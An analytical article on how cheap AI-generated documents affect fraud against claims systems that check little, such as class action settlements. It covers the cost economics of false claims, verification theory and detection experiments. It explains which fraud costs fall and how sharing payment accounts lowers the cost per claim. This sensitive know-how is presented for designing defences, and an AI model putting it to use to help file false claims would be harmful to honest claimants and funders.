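# Generative AI and fraud against claims systems that check little

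## How claims systems that check little work

A low-verification claims system pays many people mainly on the basis of their own statements and documents that anyone can easily copy. The class action settlement is the clearest example. One lawsuit resolves the complaints of thousands or millions of people against a company, and each can collect a modest sum by filling in a form. Some public benefits, many small insurance claims and some grant programmes work in a similar way. Their designers relied on lying to be more trouble than it was worth, or at least on few people bothering to do it. Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images and whole documents, weakens that safeguard because a plausible receipt or applicant is now very easy to fabricate. Whether fraud has grown as a result depends a good deal on what one counts.

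### One claim, from notice to payment

*Shah v. Fandom, Inc.*, a privacy case in the federal court for the Northern District of California, followed the usual course. The plaintiffs alleged that Fandom installed three trackers in the browsers of visitors to GameSpot, a video game site, without their consent. Fandom denied breaking any law and settled for $1.2 million. According to the GameSpot Settlement's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the class includes everyone who visited the site while in California between 5 January 2023 and 16 December 2025 and had their IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) collected by the trackers.

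A claim starts with a notice. The court appoints a firm, called the settlement administrator, to notify the class, receive and screen claims, and pay them. The administrator writes to the people whose addresses the defendant company holds, but often the company holds few or none. In that case, according to *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), a staff study by the US Federal Trade Commission, the administrator advertises the settlement in the press, on websites or on social media, and people come forward on their own.

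A person who sees the notice fills in a form on a settlement website, typically giving contact details and, if the case concerns a product, what they bought. The form usually includes a self-attestation, the claimant's signed statement that the claim is true, made without outside proof. In a case like Fandom's, a claimant could probably offer little else, because hardly anyone keeps a record of visiting a games site three years ago, let alone of a tracker logging the visit.

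Administrators then screen the claims by reviewing the forms and any supporting papers. They reject or query a claim that is incomplete or contradicts itself, but a false claim that is complete and consistent gives them no reason to do either. In the settlements FTC staff examined, administrators approved 86% of the claims they received.

The court approved the GameSpot settlement on 19 May 2026, with payment to follow 90 days after the approval became final. Each valid claimant gets a proportionate share of what is left in the fund, paid by cheque unless they chose PayPal or Venmo. Lawyers may take up to a third and the class representative up to $5,000, which leaves at least $795,000 before the administrator's costs. If 10,000 people claimed honestly, each would get a little under $80. If the administrator also paid 10,000 false claims, each honest claimant would get a little under $40,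 and Fandom would pay the same total. In settlements that promise each claimant a set sum, fraud raises the company's own bill (Carrier Management, 2024).

### What a check has to establish

Before paying a claim, whoever runs a claims system needs to know that the claimant exists and is the person applying (identity), that the event or entitlement is real (entitlement), and that the money will reach that person (payment).

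Most documents a claimant submits help prove one of three things. A copy of a passport or utility bill is meant to prove identity. A receipt, a payslip, a photograph of a dented car or a doctor's letter is meant to prove entitlement, and a bank statement in the claimant's name ties the payment to that person. The claimant supplies all of these as copies, and a generated document (one made or altered with generative AI) can stand in for any of them. A signed declaration proves nothing, but it attaches a penalty to lying about entitlement. That penalty only deters someone a prosecutor could find, so it has no effect when the person named on the declaration does not exist.

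Two kinds of check rely much less on copies the claimant submits. A source check confirms a fact with the body that holds the record, for instance by looking up a claimant in the company's sales data. Identity proofing establishes that the named applicant exists and is the person applying, for instance by comparing a live video of their face with an official photograph.

Paying claims by paper cheque used to verify claimants to some extent, though not by design, because somebody had to receive the cheque at a postal address and pay it in under the name printed on it. *Rising Fraudulent Claims Submitted to Class Action Settlement Funds Heighten Settlement Risk* (2024), by the law firm Jones Day, observes that the surge in suspect claims coincided with a move from paper processing to digital payment through services such as Zelle, PayPal and Venmo. It presents the timing only as a correlation.

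False claims and the attempts to stop them come with a small vocabulary:

- A *stolen identity* is a real person's details in the hands of someone using them without consent. Example: a thief claims a settlement payment in the name of a woman whose address leaked in a data breach.
- A *synthetic identity* is an invented person, often a blend of real and made-up details. Example: a child's genuine Social Security number with a fictitious adult name and birth date.
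- A *bot-filed claim* is one that automated software submits, usually among many. Example: a script sends in 5,000 forms overnight.
- A *fraud indicator* is a sign that makes a claim suspect without proving it false. Example: 300 claimants name the same payment account.
- A *false rejection* is an honest claimant whom a check turns away or puts off. Example: a man who really bought the shampoo gives up when the website demands a receipt.

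Claims filed in bulk, including by bots, can be legitimate. Lewis (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges Created by Bulk Filers in Modern Class Action Administration*, written for the settlement administrator Kroll, explains that law firms, digital platforms and businesses that take over other people's claims file in large batches, as do automated claim-generation tools. A batch of several thousand claims may therefore well include real class members. Shared accounts are also ambiguous evidence of fraud, since a married couple may use one PayPal login.

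A claimant who is wrongly rejected can lose more than the payment. In the GameSpot case, a class member who did nothing got no money and still lost the right to sue over the trackers. The deadline for leaving the class was 17 March 2026, a month before the deadline for claims, so anyone the administrator rejected after that date lost both the money and the right to sue. Nobody seems to have a good count of people in this position. FRT's *Class Action Administration Challenges, Part 1* reports that administrators of securities settlements, which compensate investors, now reject more claims, give vaguer reasons and allow less time to reply. FRT files claims for investors, so it sees many rejections but also has an interest in easier rules.

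### Benefits, insurance and grants

The other systems need the same three facts, but the stakes and the starting information differ.

| System | Usual payout | Proof commonly asked | Who bears a false payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class action settlement | One payment, often under $100 | Self-attestation, sometimes a receipt | Other claimants if the fund is fixed, the company if it pays per claim |
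| Public benefit | Weekly or monthly payments that can add up to thousands | Identity details, work history or income, which the agency can often compare with tax or wage records | Taxpayers, and sometimes the person whose identity a thief used |
| Insurance claim | One payment, from a phone screen to a house | Policy number, photographs, receipts, repair estimates, an inspection for larger losses | The insurer, then its customers through premiums |
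| Grant application | A few larger awards | Proposal, budget, registration papers, references | The funder, and the applicants who lose out |

An insurer already knows its customer, who has been paying premiums from a bank account, so its main doubts are whether the damage happened and what it cost. A benefits agency is more often deceived about identity, because a thief may be claiming on someone else's accurate wage records. A grant application mostly describes work that nobody has done yet, so the funder has no past event to verify and must judge whether the applicant is real and able to deliver. In a settlement over a cheap product with no customer list, there may be no solid evidence of identity or entitlement, which is probably why such settlements attract so many false claims for their size.

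### Why the checks are light

The obvious reason to check little is the cost of review. In the FTC sample, half of the settlements had a median payment below $69. If a reviewer costs $30 an hour and spends ten minutes on each claim, each review costs $5. Reviewing 100,000 claims on a fund like GameSpot's would then cost $500,000 out of at most $795,000, to protect payments of under $8 each. Review also delays payment, and people who have waited years for a lawsuit to end do not want another year of correspondence about a receipt. Courts also watch administrative costs. The Northern District of California's *Procedural Guidance for Class Action Settlements* tells the parties to seek competing bids from administrators and, once the money has gone out, to report the administrative costs alongside the number of claims.

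Low take-up, meaning that few entitled people claim, did the most to shape the rules. The standard figures are now dated. FTC staff collected 149 consumer cases from seven large administrators, mostly from 2013 to 2015, and found a median claims rate of 9%. When they weighted each case by the number of people notified, the rate fell to 4%. Campaigns that posted a packet with a claim form averaged about 10%, postcards about 6% and email about 3%. Rates were low partly because people did not believe the notices. In a companion experiment, under half of respondents recognised that a settlement email was about a settlement or refund.

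These rates are the number of claims filed, including false ones, divided by the number of notices sent directly to people. Counting false claims probably mattered little in 2014, but a high claims rate may now mean either that a notice campaign worked or that bots found the website.

Advocates and judges responded to single-digit claim rates by pushing to make claiming easier. The Class Defense Blog, written by lawyers who defend companies, describes how online forms became normal, courts grew reluctant to insist on receipts, and far fewer forms came to require a signature under penalty of perjury. These lawyers want stricter proof, and their account reflects that, but the sequence of changes is little disputed.

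The evidence on whether strict forms drove honest people away is less clear than either side suggests. The FTC staff found no statistically significant link between documentation requirements and the claims rate. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another US agency, had earlier studied settlements over financial products and found that claims rates fell by nearly 90% where claimants had to supply documentary proof, according to JD Supra's *FTC Seeks Information on Class Action*. Neither agency ran an experiment, so other differences between settlements could hide or exaggerate a deterrent effect. For example, settlements that demand receipts may also pay more or involve purchases that people remember better.

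Defence lawyers want the perjury wording on claim forms to scare off cheats, and class lawyers oppose it because it may scare off honest people. Bloomberg Law's *Surprising Results From FTC Study of Class Settlement Claims Response Rates* concludes from the FTC data that it probably does neither, since forms with the wording drew only very slightly fewer claims, a gap that chance could explain. That conclusion seems fair for honest claimants but is weaker for cheats. If, say, 2% of filings were false at the time, the wording could have stopped half of them and reduced total claims by only 1%.

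Some critics would drop the claim form. Public Citizen's *Federal Trade Commission Issues Staff Report on Class Action Notices, Redress Methods* points out that people rarely file claims but usually cash cheques they receive, and argues that settlements should pay people directly wherever possible. This would also help prevent fraud, because everyone paid would be on the company's customer list, but it can't help in cases with no list. The Northern District of California's *Standing Order for Civil Cases Before Judge Rita F. Lin* (2026), from the judge who oversaw the GameSpot case, requires lawyers to justify any claim form they propose. It also requires a detailed fraud prevention plan, including a way to detect unusual numbers of payments to linked accounts, and an explanation of how the administrator will avoid needless hurdles for valid claimants.

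### Attempted, flagged, proved and paid

Attempted fraud covers every false claim submitted, whether or not anyone notices it. Flagged claims are those with one or more fraud indicators. Proved fraud covers claims that a court or a completed investigation has established as false. Paid fraud is the money that reached the people behind false claims.

The amounts of attempted, flagged, proved and paid fraud can differ widely. Suppose a settlement pays $10 a claim and receives 100,000 claims, of which 30,000 are false, so attempted fraud is $300,000. Screening software flags 25,000 claims, 23,000 of them false and 2,000 honest, and the administrator refuses them all. The 7,000 false claims that were not flagged are paid, so paid fraud is $70,000, and the 2,000 honest claims are false rejections. Investigators later prove 50 cases. In practice the administrator sees only the 25,000 flags, and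 only the 50 proved cases appear in the public record. Nobody directly observes paid fraud or false rejections, the two numbers that matter most.

The best-known statistic in this area counts claims flagged as suspicious, but it has been repeated as a count of fraudulent claims. According to the Ontario Bar Association's *Attack of the Bots*, Western Alliance Settlement Services, which provides banking to settlement administrators, reported in April 2024 that claims with "significant indicia of fraud" had risen from just over 400,000 in 2021 to just over 80 million in 2023. Jones Day describes the 2023 figure as "80 million fraudulent claims" received by a single administrator. Wider or more sensitive screening could explain some of the rise, though a two-hundredfold increase is hard to explain that way alone. The increase is also not evidence about AI in particular. Jones Day points to bots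 and digital payments, and the Class Defense Blog mentions AI mainly as something likely to make the problem worse later.

Estimates of the money paid to fraudsters are far vaguer. Steve Weisbrot, who runs the settlement administrator Angeion Group, said in Claims Journal's *US Class Action Settlements Flooded With Fraudulent Claims by Scammers* (2024) that the total is hard to measure because successful fraudsters are not caught. He thought it reasonable to suppose that they had taken millions of dollars in recent years. That would be consistent with the 80 million flagged claims if, for example, one in a hundred got through and paid $10, for a loss of $8 million. Weisbrot also argued that "Someone is making money off of it, or it would stop." This is plausible but not certain, since fraudsters can misjudge their odds. To profit, they must exceed the break-even pass rate, the share of false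 claims that must succeed to cover the cost of filing them all.

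## The economics of a false claim

Someone who files false claims for money has to make the successful ones pay for the failures. For a single attempt, on average:

profit = (pass rate × payout) − (evidence + identity + filing + payment account) − expected punishment

The pass rate is the share of false claims that the administrator pays. Evidence is the documents the form requires. Identity is the price of a stolen or synthetic name and personal details that will get through. Filing covers completing the form and answering any queries. The payment account is an account that can receive the money and that the fraudster can then empty. Expected punishment is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the resulting loss, so a 1% chance of losing $50 counts as 50 cents.

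Profit is zero when the average takings equal all the costs. Dividing both by the payout gives the break-even pass rate:

break-even pass rate = total cost ÷ payout

Total cost here includes expected punishment. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) derives the same condition for email scams. A scammer who tries everyone makes money only if the share of people who will pay exceeds C/(G + C), where C is the cost of an attempt and G is the net gain from a success, so G + C is the payout. In Herley's example, if 1% of targets will pay, the net gain from a success has to be 99 times the cost of an attempt.

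Suppose a settlement pays $30 and asks for a receipt. The costs below are invented to illustrate what changes when fabrication becomes cheap.

| Cost per false claim | Receipt forged by hand | Receipt generated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | $6.00 | $0.05 |
| Filing and answering queries | $4.00 | $0.05 |
| Identity | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Payment account | $0.70 | $0.70 |
| Expected punishment | $0.50 | $0.50 |
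| Total | $12.00 | $2.10 |
| Break-even pass rate at a $30 payout | 40% | 7% |

Suppose the administrator pays one false claim in five, so each attempt brings in $6 on average. If the cost of an attempt falls from $12 to $2.10, the average result changes from a loss of $6 to a profit of $3.90, even though the administrator's checks are as good as before.

A lower cost per attempt affects small payouts most. When an attempt cost $12, a $10 settlement wasn't worth defrauding even if every false claim succeeded. At $2.10, fraud becomes profitable once more than 21% of false claims succeed. But AI should matter less for settlements that ask only for self-attestation than for systems that relied on a receipt or a letter to deter fraud. Self-attestation never required claimants to produce evidence, and scripts could fill in the forms before generative AI existed.

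### Which costs fall

Generative AI can produce a receipt, a supporting letter or a photograph of damage in seconds. It makes each one different, which matters because administrators used to catch batches of false claims by spotting repeated wording or images. It can also answer an administrator's questions. A letter asking a claimant to explain a discrepancy was once a decent check because replying took a fraudster several minutes per claim. Herley explains the Nigerian email scam by the same kind of labour. Sending the first email takes almost no work but the conversation that follows takes a lot, so scammers open with an absurd story that drives away everyone except the most gullible. If software handles the conversations, a fraudster can pursue many more unpromising ones.

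The closest thing to field evidence comes from online shopping in China, where many platforms refund buyers without asking for the goods back. In *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 merchants and 13 platform workers, who described buyers submitting AI-made pictures of mouldy durians, cracked shoes and snapped phone cases. One merchant reported that a single altered image had supported claims against four shops at once. A platform worker said that the platform more or less automatically approved refund-only appeals of up to 20 yuan (about $3) and absorbed the loss, because proving a fake could cost more than the product. This is, in effect, a fixed-payout claims system. However, the interviewees had seen only the fakes they noticed, and none of them was a fraudster, so their view that fabrication costs next to nothing is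 an informed guess.

The same interviews show that false claims still took some money and physical work. The groups behind the larger schemes still bought grey-market phone numbers to register accounts, and some buyers still tore clothes or broke mirrors by hand when editing wasn't enough.

*Identities get cheaper more slowly.* A forged picture of a driving licence isn't enough if somebody looks up the number. The fraudster needs a name and number that match a real record, or an account with enough history to look normal, and generative AI doesn't create either. Forged pictures were also fairly cheap already. Underground sellers of fake identity documents appear to rely mainly on templates and ordinary image editing, with AI in a minor role, according to *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026). But matching only protects a settlement if somebody does it.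 If a settlement accepts any name with a plausible postal address, a false identity was already close to free before generative AI.

*Payment accounts are the other bottleneck.* Herley points out that thieves can steal bank passwords by the million but still have to recruit people to move the money. One account can serve many claims, though, so the price per claim can be lower than the price of an account. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) works out the effect for systems that try to make fake identities expensive, for example by requiring a phone number for each one. If a number costs K and supports m identities, and each identity also has a cost c of its own, the price per identity is K/m + c instead of K + c. If five accounts share a $1 phone number and each needs 20 cents of other inputs, an account costs 40 cents, not $1.20. Using published prices for phone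 verification, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues found that counting the full price of a phone number for every account overstated the fraudster's costs by 1.6 to 4.3 times.

Sharing one payment account among five claims in the $30 example would cut the account cost per claim from 70 cents to 14 cents and the break-even pass rate from 7% to about 5%. A cap on sharing raises the cost per claim again, and in the model of Maleki and colleagues a low enough cap does so without raising the cost for someone with only one identity. Loosening a cap lowers the cost of an attack. When Tor, an anonymity network run on volunteers' servers, raised its limit from two servers per internet address to eight, the modelled cost of controlling a quarter of one sensitive part of the network fell by between 8% and 72%, depending on how much addresses cost relative to servers. For a settlement, a cap of two claims per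 payment account would let a married couple share an account, but not a family of five.

*The risk of arrest remains.* *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of identity document fraud, mentions a seller of more than 10,000 AI-generated documents who was arrested and pleaded guilty. One case doesn't show how often fraudsters are caught, and someone who sells documents to strangers leaves more evidence than someone who uses them. But using a generated receipt doesn't make a claim payment harder to trace.

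*The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes a "cost collapse" that covers both realistic content and what it calls identity artifacts. That seems right for content but is too strong for the whole claim, at least where the administrator checks identity or limits the use of accounts. In the table, $2.00 of the remaining $2.10 cost has nothing to do with fabrication, so the break-even pass rate would only fall from 7% to 6.7% if AI became free.

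Even a small cost per claim can make fraud unprofitable. If attempts are free, any success is profitable and there is no reason for restraint, as Herley observes of spam. But at $2.10 per attempt, a fraudster who gets 3% of claims through loses money if each settlement is $30, and presumably goes elsewhere.

### Fixed payouts and shared funds

If a settlement promises $30 to every valid claimant, a fraudster's ten-thousandth successful claim is worth as much as the first. The only natural limits on the number of claims are the supply of identities and accounts, and the attention that filing so many attracts.

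When all approved claimants share one fund, each successful false claim also shrinks the fraudster's other payments. Suppose $600,000 is available, 10,000 honest people claim, and half of all false claims are approved. Without fraud, each honest claimant would get $60. A successful false claim costs the fraudster two attempts on average, or $24 at the old cost and $4.20 at the new one.

If only one person is cheating, that person has a reason to stop early. Past a certain point, an additional successful claim takes more from the cheat's existing payments than it brings in. The most profitable stopping point is where the total number of approved claims equals

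√(honest claims × fund ÷ cost per success)

With AI-generated receipts, about 37,800 claims are approved, roughly 27,800 of them false, and each pays about $16. At the old cost, about 15,800 claims would have been approved, and each would have paid about $38.

When many fraudsters act independently, they don't hold back, because each files only a few of the claims and almost all of the dilution falls on other people. New fraudsters keep arriving until the payment drops to what a successful claim costs them, which is $24 at the old cost and $4.20 at the new one. Doubling the fund would roughly double the number of claims and leave the payment unchanged. Honest claimants would get $42,000 of the $600,000.

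Fraudsters would hardly benefit either, since they would collect $558,000 but spend $558,000 on about 266,000 attempts. The economist Gary Becker made this point about theft in general in a footnote (Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*). If theft is a competitive trade, thieves' time, equipment and risk add up to about as much as their victims lose, so theft mostly wastes resources rather than transferring them.

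Real settlements would approach this limit only roughly. Nobody knows the final payment until the deadline has passed, and fraudsters don't share their results because, as Herley puts it, "in crime competition only reduces return". They could therefore file too many claims, and everyone would lose, including honest claimants. They could also set off an alarm well before reaching a quarter of a million claims. The pass rate would probably fall below one half during a surge of that size, because volume is a fraud indicator.

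The example also suggests that dilution is weak protection. It works best against a single large operator and hardly at all against thousands of people who each file a few false claims, and cheap AI tools seem likely to increase the number of such people. One merchant told Zhang and colleagues that more people started making fakes once anyone could produce one by typing an instruction.

### Why a check has to cost a liar more

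A check can only separate honest claimants from liars if it is harder for the liars to pass. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gave the standard version of this argument, about education. Suppose that some workers produce goods worth 1 and others goods worth 2, and that employers can't tell them apart. Schooling of amount y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones only y/2. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* of schooling and 1 to everyone else.

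The less productive workers will skip school if 2 − y* is less than 1, so y* must be above 1. The more productive workers will go if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1, so y* must be below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts people correctly, even if school teaches them nothing. If schooling cost both groups the same, they would all make the same choice, and employers couldn't use a diploma to tell them apart.

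Asking for a receipt used to deter small false claims. A buyer who had kept it could upload it in a minute, while a liar had to spend half an hour making one, which was too much trouble for $30. With AI, a liar can make one for a few cents. The honest buyer still has to search through old emails, and one who threw the receipt away can't comply. The requirement may then turn away more honest people than liars, which would be worse than having no requirement.

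In Spence's example, any requirement between 1 and 2 distinguishes productive workers from less productive ones, but a higher requirement burdens the productive workers more with nothing gained. An administrator who responds to better fakes by asking for three documents instead of one risks burdening honest claimants in the same way, unless the extra two are harder for liars to produce. Chinese merchants make a demand that is harder for liars when they ask for a video of the damaged item from several angles, which is easier to film for a buyer who is holding it. However, one merchant said that most customers refused to provide unboxing videos, and if honest customers refuse too, the merchant learns very little from a refusal. Better video generation would also make these videos easier to fake.

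Spence distinguished signals, which a person can change by spending money or effort, from indices, which a person cannot change. A receipt is a signal. An entry in the retailer's own sales records is closer to an index, since a claimant cannot edit it, and looking it up requires nothing from the claimant.

There is some evidence from hiring that AI weakens signals of this sort. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses data from the freelance job site Freelancer.com to simulate a market in which written applications no longer reveal anything about ability. Compared with the market before AI, employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Because the simulation assumes the signal is lost completely, these figures are closer to a worst case than a measurement. *AI and the Market for Signals* (Cetemen and Ozdenoren,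 2026) cites an estimate by Cui and colleagues that the link between the quality of a cover letter and the chance of a callback fell by half after an AI writing tool was introduced. Employers gave more weight to work histories instead. A job applicant with a polished letter isn't necessarily lying, so the parallel with false claims is loose, but one would expect administrators to respond as the employers did.

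In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, when weaker workers buy AI output, stronger workers often have to do more to stand out, until AI becomes so cheap that standing out is no longer worthwhile. Honest claimants could likewise have to do more to show that their claims are real as the standard of proof rises.

#### Paying to find out the truth

An administrator can also pay to verify a claim instead of relying on what the claimant submits. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a contract between two parties, such as an insurer and a customer, where only the customer knows the size of a loss. The insurer can learn it, without error, by paying a fee. When nobody checks, the payment can't depend on the customer's report, because the customer would report whatever paid best. The best contract leaves small losses unchecked and uninsured,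 and checks and pays larger ones, which is one reason many insurance policies have a deductible.

Low-verification claims systems break this rule, and in Townsend's model everyone would claim. Real systems survived because people were deterred from lying by things the model leaves out, including conscience, fear and the effort of forging a receipt. Generative AI reduces that effort but leaves conscience and fear roughly where they were, which is one reason to doubt that all honest people will start cheating.

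Other economists include the cost of lying in their models. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) summarises 1989 work by Lacker and Weinberg in which customers can falsify their losses at a cost. Lacker and Weinberg worked out the best contract that gives nobody a reason to lie, then showed that a contract that tolerates some falsification can be better. The right amount of fraud may therefore not be zero, since stopping the last few false claims can cost more than paying them. How much fraud to tolerate depends on how expensive lying is, so a policy that made sense in 2015 may not make sense now if lying has become cheaper.

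Townsend also showed that checking at random can beat a fixed rule about which cases to check. For small claims, though, random audits must be very frequent to deter fraud unless people who fail them also face a penalty. Suppose an administrator audits one claim in ten, always finds the truth, and only refuses the false ones. A false claim for $30 is then worth $27 on average, against a cost of $2.10. To make fraud unprofitable by refusal alone, the administrator would have to audit more than 93% of claims. With audits at 10%, the penalty for failing one would have to be about $250 on top of the lost payment.

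#### Fear of punishment

Becker's essay is about where that $250 would come from. In Becker's account, people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and effort elsewhere. For a person who is indifferent to risk, only the probability of punishment multiplied by its size matters, so halving one while doubling the other changes nothing. Becker noted that judges widely believe the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. If they are right, offenders must on balance like risk.

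In both versions, the threat of prosecution does little to deter small false claims. If the chance of prosecution for a false $30 claim is one in 100,000, a $10,000 fine is worth 10 cents as a deterrent, and stricter perjury wording on the form would add almost nothing. Prosecutors can't easily raise the probability either. Becker estimated that each arrest for the most serious felonies cost US authorities about $2,000 in 1965, and nobody will spend that on one false receipt. Large operations have much more to fear than someone who files five claims. The 50 cents in the table would correspond to someone who files 10,000 claims and faces a 1% chance of losing $500,000 in money, liberty and legal bills.

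An administrator can penalize fraud without going to court by cancelling every claim linked to one that fails an audit. If 50 false claims share a payment account and the administrator audits a tenth of claims, the chance that all 50 escape an audit is about 0.5%. The batch would cost $105 to file and bring in about $8 on average. But the rule depends on finding the links, and if one client of a law firm that files in bulk lied, it would also punish the firm's honest clients.

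### What a screen lets through

Most administrators screen every claim, cheaply and imperfectly, and how well this works depends heavily on what share of the claims are false. Suppose a screen stops 95% of false claims and wrongly refuses 5% of honest ones. If 20 of 1,000 claims are false, it stops 19 of them and refuses 49 honest claims. If 200 are false, it stops 190 and refuses 40 honest claims.

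| | 900 claims are false | 100 claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims paid | 45 | 5 |
| Honest claims paid | 95 | 855 |
| False claims refused | 855 | 95 |
| Honest claims refused | 5 | 45 |
| Share of payments that go to false claims | 32% | 0.6% |
| Share of refusals that hit honest people | 0.6% | 32% |

Suppose a screen correctly judges 95% of honest claims and 95% of false ones. If 900 of 1,000 claims are false, nearly every refusal is correct, but almost a third of the payments go to fraudsters. If only 100 are false, almost all the payments are correct, but nearly a third of the refusals are wrong. A check introduced during a wave of fraud may therefore look much worse after the wave passes, because it then refuses few claims and many of the people it refuses are honest and angry.

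The number of refusals isn't a count of fraud either. In the first case the screen refuses 860 claims when 900 are false, and in the second it refuses 140 when 100 are. An administrator who knows the error rates can work out the number of false claims by subtracting 50 from the refusals and dividing by 0.9. But if better forgeries reduce the share of false claims that the screen stops from 95% to 50%, and the administrator doesn't notice, the same correction gives the wrong answer. With 900 false claims the screen now refuses 455, and the administrator estimates that 450 were false, so fraud appears to have halved when it hasn't changed.

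Whether the screen deters fraud depends on the payout. If 5% of false claims pass and each attempt costs $2.10, fraud is profitable only on payouts above $42. At the old cost of $12, the same screen would have made fraud unprofitable on payouts up to $240. Screens that rely on people reading the documents probably pass far more than 5% of false claims. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which only 14 of 132 judgements on altered files raised a concern attributable to an actual edit.

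Fraudsters lose money on attempts that were never going to pay, which Herley calls the attacker's false positives. When good targets are scarce, fraudsters have to be selective, and they miss many of the good ones too. In an example where a success brings nine times the cost of an attempt, cutting the share of viable targets tenfold, from 10% to 1%, cuts the number of successful attacks by a factor of almost 24. In another example, splitting the same victims into 20 groups that each need a different approach cuts successful attacks by a factor of 17.

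Settlements that use similar forms and screening therefore help fraudsters, because what works on one is likely to work on the next. But fraudsters only need to choose targets carefully when attempts are expensive. In the $30 example, the net gain from a success rises from 1.5 times the cost of an attempt to 13 times, and at that ratio trying every claims system is profitable if even one in ten pays false claims.

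### Predictions

The costs in these examples are made up and the models are simple, so they are useful for what they rule out. If the account above is roughly right, records and experiments should show the following.

1. Fraud should grow fastest where documents or written explanations used to be the main obstacle. A rise confined to settlements that ask for nothing but a signature would point to bots and digital payments instead of generative AI.
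2. Fraudsters should move into smaller payouts than before. They should still avoid the very smallest ones if identities and accounts cost anything.
3. Documents should become more varied while payment accounts, phone numbers and devices keep repeating. If large numbers of false claims turn up with no shared inputs at all, then identities and accounts have also become cheap, and the claim that AI removes the cost of fraud would be much closer to the truth.
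4. Schemes with fixed payouts should attract more false claims than shared funds with the same expected payment, although the gap should be small where many unconnected people are cheating. In badly hit shared funds, payments should sink towards a few dollars regardless of how much money the company put in.
5. Asking for more documents should do little to the number of false claims and may lower the number of honest ones. Identity proofing, source checks and limits on shared payment accounts should reduce attempts, not just payments, because fraudsters stop trying when they expect to lose money. A sharp fall in applications after a new check is not enough to confirm this, since honest people may have given up as well. Telling the two apart takes some independent evidence about who left.

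## Experiments on people reviewing documents

The pass rates in the examples above were assumptions. Several 2026 experiments measured how often people miss forged documents, how often they reject genuine ones, or both. None involved claims handlers working on real claims.

### Three loan reviewers and 134 altered files

The loan-document test by Ren and colleagues is the closest to a claims desk. It used 47 genuine PDFs that 12 banks, brokerages, card issuers, employers and payroll firms had issued to the first author between 2024 and 2026. AI agents using an in-house PDF editor replaced the owner's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three invented loan applicants. Some edits failed, so the three applicants' packages contained 47, 42 and 45 files. The agents left all amounts, dates and balances unchanged, and the editor kept each issuer's fonts and layout, so each forgery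 was a real record under an invented person's name.

The editing also left mistakes, such as an account number ending in different digits in two parts of the same statement, or one applicant having different taxpayer numbers on two tax forms. The team knowingly kept these mismatches so the reviewers had something to find.

The reviewers were three freelancers from Upwork, an online marketplace, who had all worked as loan processors or underwriters (the people who assess loan applications). Each reviewed one package for a fixed fee of $25 or $30. The job was advertised as taking one to three hours, or between 75 seconds and just over four minutes per file. The reviewers knew they were helping with research but not that anyone had altered the files. They were told to do an ordinary loan review, note any doubts about authenticity, and mark each file Clear, Suspicious or Insufficient information,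 with a reason. One reviewer skipped two files.

They marked 115 of the 132 files Clear and 15 Suspicious. Twelve of the 15 suspicions pointed to something the editing had caused. The other three concerned a large transfer, an account with a zero balance and some oddly small tax amounts, all present in the genuine originals. They marked the last two files Insufficient information because the editing had left a balance letter that no longer matched the brokerage account it described. In total, they noticed an effect of the editing in 14 files (10.6%), or 12 (9.1%) if only those marked Suspicious count.

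| Mismatched numbers in the file | Judgements | Concerns that an edit explained |
|---|---|---|
| Within the file itself | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Only against other files in the package | 78 | 5 (6%) |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

All 14 were based on numbers that disagreed, and no complaint about a document's appearance identified an edit. Most mismatches still went unreported. For example, nobody mentioned that the account numbers on payslips differed from those on the bank statements. The table can't show how much the mismatches mattered, because its rows contain different kinds of document. Most of the 31 files without a mismatch were credit card statements, while tax and payroll forms made up much of the middle row.

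On seven savings statements, reviewers wrote that transactions looked cropped or edited, or that the background was inconsistent, but the genuine statements have the same shaded bands. Those seven judgements count as successes only because the reviewer also cited a mismatched account number. Adding the three mistaken suspicions, and one judgement that queried a genuine income figure alongside a real mismatch, 11 of the 132 judgements (8%) objected to something that was also in the original. If the reviewers had raised the same objections to the originals, they would have queried honest files nearly as often as they caught forged ones. This is speculative, because a reviewer who has already found a wrong account number may start to see other problems that aren't there. Ren and colleagues included no genuine files, so their experiment can't measure false rejections.

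Each of the three reviewers also had a different package, so a reviewer's skill can't be separated from the difficulty of the package. One reviewer sent in a corrected sheet that changed 18 files from Suspicious to Clear. The first author alone decided whether an edit explained each concern, although anyone with the originals could check those decisions. The authors declare that they work for Scam.ai, which sells document fraud detection and so stands to gain from evidence that people miss forgeries.

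The 10.6% detection rate is per file, but lenders make decisions about applicants. One mismatched taxpayer number among 45 documents might be enough to stop a loan, so a lender's chance of catching a fraudulent applicant could be much higher. A settlement claimant usually uploads a single document, so the per-file rate is more relevant, but the reviewer has less to compare.

### Genuine receipts that people called fake

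An experiment must include genuine documents to measure false rejections. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, 20 in each of ten categories such as car damage, spoiled food, and receipts and lists. An AI model described each photograph, and six image generators each produced a version from the description, giving 1,200 synthetic images. The researchers did not hand-pick the best ones.

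The participants were 136 adults who volunteered online. Forensic training was not required. Each saw ten real and ten synthetic images, one at a time, and answered Real, Synthetic or Unsure. They knew that some of the images might be AI-generated. Excluding Unsure answers, they were right 64.8% of the time, judging 34.6% of the synthetic images to be real and 35.8% of the real images to be synthetic.

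People wrongly rejected receipts and lists at the highest rate, calling real ones synthetic in 51.3% of 119 judgements. They missed 29.1% of the synthetic ones. With photographs of damaged electronics, by contrast, people missed synthetic pictures at a higher rate (43.1%) than they rejected real ones (31.2%).

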